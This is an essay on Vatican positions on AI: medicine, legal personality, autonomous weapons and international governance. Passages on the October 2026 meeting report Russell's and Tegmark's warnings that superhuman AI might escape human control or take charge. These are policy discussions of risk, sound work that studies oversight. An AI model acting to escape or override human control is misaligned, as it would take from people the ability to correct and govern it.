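The dicasteries also resist the comparison because anyone who equates intelligence with performance may start to value people by their performance too. They insist that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person have full dignity whatever they are able to do.

This creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because if a human being can lack an ability without losing dignity, a list of things AI cannot do does not prove that AI has no dignity. The conclusion rests on the belief that God created human beings in his image, and the list mostly illustrates the difference.

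In health care, the dicasteries welcome AI that helps with diagnosis or brings treatment to isolated people. They oppose using it to replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them, which could worsen the loneliness of illness. They also oppose using it to ration treatment mainly by economic efficiency. They fear a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people receive personalized prevention while others struggle to get basic services. They say decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI".

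### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Many philosophers of mind would reject the Vatican note's starting point, the unity of body and soul. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress and efforts to escape. If functionalism is true, a machine with the right internal organization could understand things, even if it was made of silicon and had never been a child. The note's starting point rules out such a machine before the argument begins, so functionalists have no reason to accept the note's conclusion.

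The dicasteries also use "functionalist" for the habit of valuing people by the work they can do. This differs from the view that minds are defined by what they do, since someone can hold that view and still believe that every person has equal worth.

A simpler objection to the dicasteries' point about bodies is that engineers can put AI into a robot. The Academy knew this, having devoted its 2019 assembly to robots. A robot's sensors and motors probably do not amount to what the dicasteries mean by experience in the flesh, but the dicasteries would then have to say what the robot still lacks.

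In the dicasteries' defense, functionalism is an assumption too. Anyone who infers from how well a machine does a task that it understands or feels something is relying on a disputed theory of mind. The dicasteries say openly that they write from the Christian tradition, and they do not claim to have a proof that would satisfy everyone.

Part of their conclusion can also stand without any theory of the soul. A patient cannot sue a diagnostic program and a medical board cannot strike it off, whatever happens inside it. If a hospital named the program as the responsible party, an injured patient would have nobody to answer for the harm. This gives hospitals good reason not to treat today's AI as responsible, and it seems to me the better argument for medicine. It proves less, though, because it leaves open whether some future system could have experiences of its own, the possibility Al-Khalili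 had asked the Academy to prepare for.

### The congress on AI and medicine

The Academy applied these ideas to hospitals and clinics at "AI and Medicine: The Challenge of Human Dignity", a congress in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025. It organized the event with the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations, whose president was Bernard Ars. The press release announced 26 speakers (Pontifical Academy for Life, *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity*, 2025). The draft programme included reports on the use of AI in Italy, India and North America, a study of dermatologists, and a talk by Palazzani on keeping a "human in the loop" to supervise the system (Pontifical Academy for Life, *AI and Medicine*, 2025). Wooden (2025), in *Pope asks for extra care when using AI in medicine*, identified two main concerns at the meeting, the ethical use of AI and the personal connection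 between patients and health professionals.

In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*, Pope Leo XIV (2025) observed that people now deal with machines "as if they were interlocutors" and may forget how to recognize what is truly human. He acknowledged that technology had brought significant benefits to medicine, but said that a health professional's work is never merely solving a problem, and that the more fragile a life is, the more is required of those who care for it. He also warned of the economic interests at stake and called for cooperation across borders.

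Pegoraro, a physician, afterwards warned against "transforming health and illness into mere numerical data", because a patient's illness also consists of emotions and fears (Giribaldi, 2025, *Medical professionals gather in the Vatican to discuss AI and healthcare*). He called the ability to personalize treatment "an irreplaceable medical skill". He said the Church should not rush to call tools such as ChatGPT good or bad but should find out how they work and whether they are transparent and free of bias.

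Pegoraro's claim about personalizing treatment needs some qualification. Otmar Kloiber, secretary general of the World Medical Association, told the same journalists that AI can make treatment more precise and sometimes even more "personal". Software may well be better than a doctor at choosing a drug or dose to suit a patient's biology. Pegoraro's claim is much stronger if personalizing treatment means finding out what a frightened patient wants and can bear.

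Pegoraro and Ars signed the congress's conclusions, published as the Pontifical Academy for Life's two-page *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). They want AI to help doctors and never to replace their "expertise, empathy, or accountability". They say a doctor should be able to explain how a system reached its recommendation and should not be "hypnotized" by its results. Doctors should also watch for bias from incomplete data and press developers to use data that represent all patients. People can contribute to the common good by sharing their medical data, they add, but it has to be a free choice.

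The statement is more specific about responsibility than the Rome Call is. It distinguishes errors caused by a doctor's improper use of a system from those caused by the hospital that manages it or the company that made it. Suppose a program for reading chest scans was trained only on scans of adults. If a doctor uses it on a child against the instructions, the doctor is at fault. If the hospital has set it to ignore small shadows, the hospital is at fault, and if the program misses obvious tumors in adults, the company should be held responsible. But many errors will be harder to assign. A doctor may follow a plausible recommendation that she had no practical way of checking, and the statement offers little help in deciding how much of the blame is hers.

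Pegoraro and Ars want all patients to benefit from AI, wherever they live and whatever they earn. Kloiber described the opposite outcome, in which AI becomes cheap care for people who cannot afford a doctor. The statement ends with the limits of technology. Doctors must sometimes accompany a patient whom no treatment can help, and Pegoraro and Ars fear that, because of AI's successes, people will gradually come to see medicine only as a technique for curing.

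### When the machine is more accurate

Eleven months later, Microsoft, one of the Rome Call's first signatories, published results that challenged this position. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's diagnostic system had solved 83 percent of a set of very hard cases, while physicians had solved 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

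The test imitates how a doctor works toward a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes how the researchers turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The system or the doctor decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information only on request. Revell (2026) explained in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system simulates a panel of clinical experts.

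In the first version, in 2025, the 21 physicians in the comparison could not consult textbooks or colleagues, an obvious weakness that Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticized in *AI vs doctors*. Microsoft has since dealt with part of that criticism. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, still 47 points behind the system. The doctors were generalists, though, and a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. The test also did not measure what happened to patients, as EconoTimes pointed out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

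Pegoraro and Ars said AI could not replace expertise, empathy or accountability, and the study's results bear mainly on expertise. A program that diagnoses better than the doctor supervising it is not much like an assistant, and it is harder to argue on safety grounds that it should "remain subordinate to the physician's clinical reasoning". The study did not test empathy, and its results do not affect accountability, because a more accurate program still cannot answer to a patient for its mistakes.

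But keeping the final decision human may lead to more wrong diagnoses. Of 1,000 patients with cases like the hardest ones in the study, the system alone would diagnose 830 correctly and 170 wrongly. If the doctor in charge mistakenly overruled one in ten of the correct diagnoses, 83 patients would lose the right answer. To make up for that, the doctor would have to correct 83 of the system's 170 errors, or 49 percent, which looks unlikely for a generalist who solves 36 percent of such cases overall. With the emergency figures, the same doctor would lose 80 correct diagnoses and have to correct 80 of 200 errors, or 40 percent. Physicians solved 47 percent of the emergency cases, so human review there might correct at least as many errors as it introduces, unless doctors also tend to misdiagnose the cases the system gets wrong.

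The rule in *Antiqua et nova* is easier to defend than it looks from these numbers, because it concerns decisions about treatment. A program may correctly diagnose lymphoma in a woman of 85, and she may still prefer three good months at home to a year of chemotherapy. Greater diagnostic accuracy doesn't settle that choice, but a doctor who knows her can help her make it. The dicasteries explicitly welcome AI's help with diagnosis, so a doctor could accept the machine's diagnosis in nearly every case and still follow their rule.

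The congress statement is more open to criticism. Pegoraro and Ars warn doctors at some length against trusting AI too much, but they don't warn about the risk of trusting it too little. If human decisions are valuable because someone is responsible for them, a doctor who mistakenly overrules a more accurate system should also be held responsible. Their wish for explainable systems could also lead to deaths if the most accurate program turned out to be one that nobody could fully explain.

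Requiring a doctor to confirm a program's diagnosis may do the most harm where doctors are scarce. Pegoraro told Catholic News Service that many countries lack basic care. In a village clinic with one nurse and a good diagnostic program, the nurse can comfort the patient, ask what he wants and take responsibility for the decision, but she probably cannot tell whether the program is right. Waiting for a doctor to confirm the diagnosis could delay treatment by weeks or prevent it altogether. Pegoraro and Ars ask for fair access in their statement but do not discuss what should happen when no doctor is available.

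## From voluntary principles to regulation, 2024 to 2026

The Rome Call depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce. From 2024, two popes asked governments for stronger measures, first a binding treaty and then international institutions to oversee AI. Pegoraro supported regulation and hosted part of the discussion in 2026, but his public statements have been more general than either pope's.

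### Francis's appeal to governments

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He reasoned that a technology used worldwide needs agreements between states as well as national laws. He wanted the treaty to both prevent harm and encourage good practice, but he did not propose a text, inspectors or penalties.

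On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to attend a summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, and spoke to its leaders about AI. He told them that a machine can choose among options using set criteria or statistics, while a human being can also weigh what the choice means. He said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and he asked governments to reconsider and ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

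Francis praised the Rome Call in the same speech, so he evidently saw no conflict between voluntary principles and a ban. But his rule on weapons goes further than algorethics. An arms maker could build ethical limits into a targeting system from the start, and Francis would still have forbidden the system to make the final choice.

Pegoraro has also asked for rules, in broad terms. He called for up-to-date laws in 2023, and in 2025 he said European Union rules were not enough to protect personal data. According to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), he said in May 2026 that current debate, including debate about governance, confirmed the Rome Call. None of these remarks goes as far as Francis's call for a treaty.

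### What Leo XIV asks for in Magnifica humanitas

Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026, the same day as Pegoraro's conference with Deloitte at the Lateran. Cardinal Pietro Parolin moderated the presentation, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*. In the encyclical, Leo called for robust regulation and called on developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

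In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, said the encyclical closely echoed established principles of international law and welcomed its defense of cooperation between states. This overlap with existing law helps diplomats, because governments find it harder to reject a rule they have already accepted in another form.

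Leo later addressed a meeting that the Academy organized on 30 October (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV, 2026). On responsibility, he directed AI experts to paragraphs 105 and 107, which require that people be able to examine decisions about developing and using AI, challenge them when necessary and obtain a remedy for harm. The Rome Call has no procedure for any of these.

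In paragraph 110, Leo says that AI must be "disarmed", by which he means more than removing it from weapons. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reported that he wanted governments, technology leaders and society to act before AI weakens relationships, critical thinking and peace. In October, though, Leo tied the word closely to force. Citing paragraphs 198 to 200, he said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

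Suppose a targeting program sends an officer 240 proposed targets during an eight-hour shift. She has two minutes for each, cannot see why the program chose them, and approves nearly all. A human has authorized every attack, but her oversight is neither informed nor effective. Engineers and commanders made the important choices months earlier, when they selected the training data and decided how much doubt to tolerate. This is why Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argued that oversight has to cover a weapon's whole life cycle, not just the moment of attack.

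Some Catholics who work on defense found the encyclical hard to accept. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) described two parts of his identity as being on opposite sides of a moral battlefield. Defenders of military AI can argue that more accurate weapons may kill fewer bystanders. Leo's demand for oversight leaves room for software that helps soldiers identify and avoid hospitals, but he opposes lethal autonomous weapons however accurate they are.

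### Should a machine have legal personality?

Leo bases his answer on paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he says that AI systems have no body, do not feel joy or pain and do not know love or responsibility from within. On that basis, he warned in the October address that granting such systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

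If the law treated a driverless van's software as a legal person, for example, a cyclist injured by the van might have to sue a defendant that owns nothing, while the manufacturer and the delivery company blamed the software.

But a legislature could avoid that result by requiring insurance or by keeping the manufacturer liable alongside the software. Companies already have legal personality, and people sue them successfully. So Leo's argument works well against a badly designed law but less well against every form of legal personality.

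It also leaves open whether machines should have rights for their own sake. If a future system could suffer, the need to hold its maker responsible would not justify ignoring its suffering. On that question Leo relies on his claim that machines feel nothing. Readers who doubt the claim will want another reason for denying such systems any protection.

### The Interdicasterial Commission on AI

On 16 May 2026, nine days before the encyclical's presentation, the Vatican announced the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a new body to coordinate its own work on AI. The commission first met on 17 June at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. Its members come from four dicasteries (doctrine, culture and education, communication, and integral human development) and three pontifical academies (life, sciences, and social sciences).

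The Academy is one of the commission's seven members and does not lead it. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development will coordinate the work for the first year, according to its article *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). The dicastery's prefect, Cardinal Michael Czerny, opened the first meeting, and Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age* calls him the commission's president.

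At the first meeting, the participants recalled earlier initiatives, including the Rome Call. They agreed to share information within the Holy See and reflect on its own use of AI, and to give guidance to the many Catholic initiatives in the field. They also discussed a map of existing projects, a possible website and guidelines for Vatican offices. These are sensible jobs for a new committee, but none of them regulates AI outside the Vatican.

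The Academy's seat on the commission gives it a regular place in the discussion, which not every Vatican academy has. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, said his academy had received no "direct invitation" to join. A week before the encyclical's presentation, Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026) also reported his remark about ethical codes. The headline identifies him only as the head of a "papal academy", so readers could easily attribute the remark to Pegoraro.

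### The dialogue of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Pegoraro's Academy partnered with the Future of Life Institute to bring the commission together with outside scientists at a meeting called "The Future of AI". The organizers presented it as a conversation between the Vatican and scientists. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months.

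Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chairs the institute. According to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, he quoted heads of AI companies predicting that AI would be in charge instead of humans, and that humanity would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought the Vatican could help steer development "onto a better pro-human path".

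Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said that the leading developers are trying to produce superhuman machines and admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. He called on them to change course "before it is too late" and build systems guaranteed to stay under control and serve human interests.

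Russell was describing what developers admit and did not give a probability of his own. His description has some support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That shows they took the possibility seriously, but the statement contained no estimate of its likelihood.

The scientists also spoke at a small private meeting shortly before they saw the pope. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, took part and describes it in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). He agreed with Russell that the current path is "untenable". He also endorsed many of Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission" (apparently the Vatican's new body) might put forward, but did not list them. Valérie Pisano, who has led the Quebec AI institute Mila, argued that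 people were mistaking one possible path for an inevitable one.

Pegoraro's published remarks are much milder. He said the meeting was valuable because scientists, institutions and the Church approach AI differently but share the question of how to keep it "genuinely at the service of the human person and the common good". Both Russell and the head of a company trying to build the machines Russell fears could accept that question.

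Leo told the participants that he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and that not enough was being done to move in the right direction. He then made five points:

1. The future of AI is not predetermined. People have a duty to guide its applications, change them and sometimes reject them (paragraphs 97 and 104). A reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.
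2. Machines are tools and should not have the legal status of persons.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions to machines. Leo encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.
4. AI must serve the common good, with its benefits shared fairly and especially with those most in need (paragraphs 71, 72 and 161).
5. The world already knows many of the right principles and now needs institutions to put them into practice, above all effective international ones (paragraph 64).

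On the third point, the English and Italian texts differ slightly. In English, Leo worries about someone whose name is on a "target list", while in Italian he worries about someone on a list of suspects, which applies more clearly to policing. In both versions he also mentions border-control databases, so his concern about reducing a person to a data point extends beyond war.

Leo called the fifth challenge perhaps the most urgent and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. The Academy had spent six years gathering signatures for a set of principles, and the pope now told its guests that agreement on principles was no longer the main problem.

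### What each of them wants done about superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Russell wants developers to stop trying to build superhuman machines on the present path and to pursue AI systems that they can guarantee will remain under control.

Benanti's published position is close to Russell's and more specific about when development could proceed. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he says that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". He requires both clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that advanced AI can be built safely and controllably. A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until nearly the same conditions are met. A company would have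 to stop development if either of Benanti's conditions were unmet, though he does not use the word "ban".

He also wants binding treaties and "red lines" under independent oversight, and he insists that AI systems remain legal objects, not legal subjects. He would not let machines make lethal decisions in war, the courts or health care. His least familiar proposal is a right to live free of AI. Despite its title, the essay is an opinion piece and does not have the authority of a papal or Vatican document.

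In the religious part of his argument, Benanti holds that human intelligence belongs to the soul and that no algorithm can possess it. A reader commented under the essay that, even if this is true, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so lacking one doesn't limit what a machine can do. That seems right, since a program without a soul could still break into a bank or design a dangerous virus. But the objection doesn't undermine Benanti's case for caution, which depends on whether people can control such systems.

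Leo's position is between Benanti's and Pegoraro's. His preference for a controllable system over a more powerful one could support strict limits on superintelligence, and he accepts that people must sometimes reject an application of AI. But in his five points he does not call for a pause or a general ban on superintelligence, or estimate the risk of extinction, and the only ban he asked for concerns weapons. A month earlier, on the flight home from France, he had told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*).

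In his quoted remarks from the October meeting and his reported remarks at the Lateran in May, Pegoraro neither endorses a pause or ban on superintelligence nor estimates the risk of extinction. Organizing an event with the Future of Life Institute does not commit him to its views. Only a statement or signature of his own would show that he agreed with Russell or with the institute's campaigns. Benanti's essay does not establish Pegoraro's position either, although the two men work together at the RenAIssance Foundation.

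### Who would enforce the rules?

Leo described the qualities of the institutions he wants but did not say who should run them, how states would vote or what would happen if a country refused to cooperate. Agreement usually fails over these details. To enforce a limit on the most powerful AI systems, for example, inspectors would have to find out which data centers were training them and how much computing power each was using. The United States and China would each have to open some of their most valuable facilities to outsiders, while suspecting the other of hiding some. The Holy See has no advanced chips to withhold, no large market to close and no means of punishing either country.

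At the United Nations in New York on 19 June 2026, the Holy See (2026) welcomed the work of a more modest institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's job is to assess risks and effects using evidence. Governments may well need such assessments before they can agree on rules, but the panel cannot impose any.

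Defenders of the Vatican's approach can reply that its strength is bringing people together. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted a summit on AI and security at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. According to *Vatican hosts Nobel laureates, experts to discuss AI security risks* (Adibuah, 2026), the encyclical inspired the event, which drew more than 200 people. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) reports that they included 30 Nobel laureates, 30 former heads of state and government, and representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three companies sent representatives even though they probably have not signed the Rome Call.

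The participants issued a declaration on international security based on cooperation, human dignity and development. Former presidents can speak more freely than serving ones, but they cannot commit their countries to such a declaration.

The treaty against cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller explosives, is a better precedent. When talks among all the major military powers stalled, Norway led a separate negotiation, and the Holy See was one of the small group of states that organized it. More than 100 states have joined the resulting 2008 convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

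A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still be worth having, because it would bind its members and might embarrass other countries. The precedent is less encouraging for superintelligence, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave nearly all of the companies capable of building the strongest models free to continue.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Soon after Leo's appeal on weapons, states belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 20 November 2026. The convention restricts particularly harmful arms. The Holy See submitted a position paper from its diplomats, and there is no sign that Pegoraro or the Academy wrote it.

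In the paper, the diplomats renewed the Holy See's call for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reported that they also wanted a specific ban on such weapons that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that they also asked for a binding treaty.

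The prohibition is narrower than the moratorium. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles does not target people, so the prohibition would cover it only if its use could be expected to kill someone by accident. A drone that recognizes and attacks soldiers would be prohibited however accurate it was.

The diplomats also worried that algorithms on opposing sides might react to each other in ways nobody had foreseen. If one country's drones treated a sudden change of course as an attack and fired, the other's could return fire within seconds, before either commander understood what had started the fighting. A human check on each side might prevent that, if the officers had time to use it.

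The conference appears to have ended without a ban. Catholic Culture's report, published the day after the conference closed, describes the Holy See's proposal but no agreement among the states. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new treaty. Russia and the United States have long resisted binding rules on these weapons.
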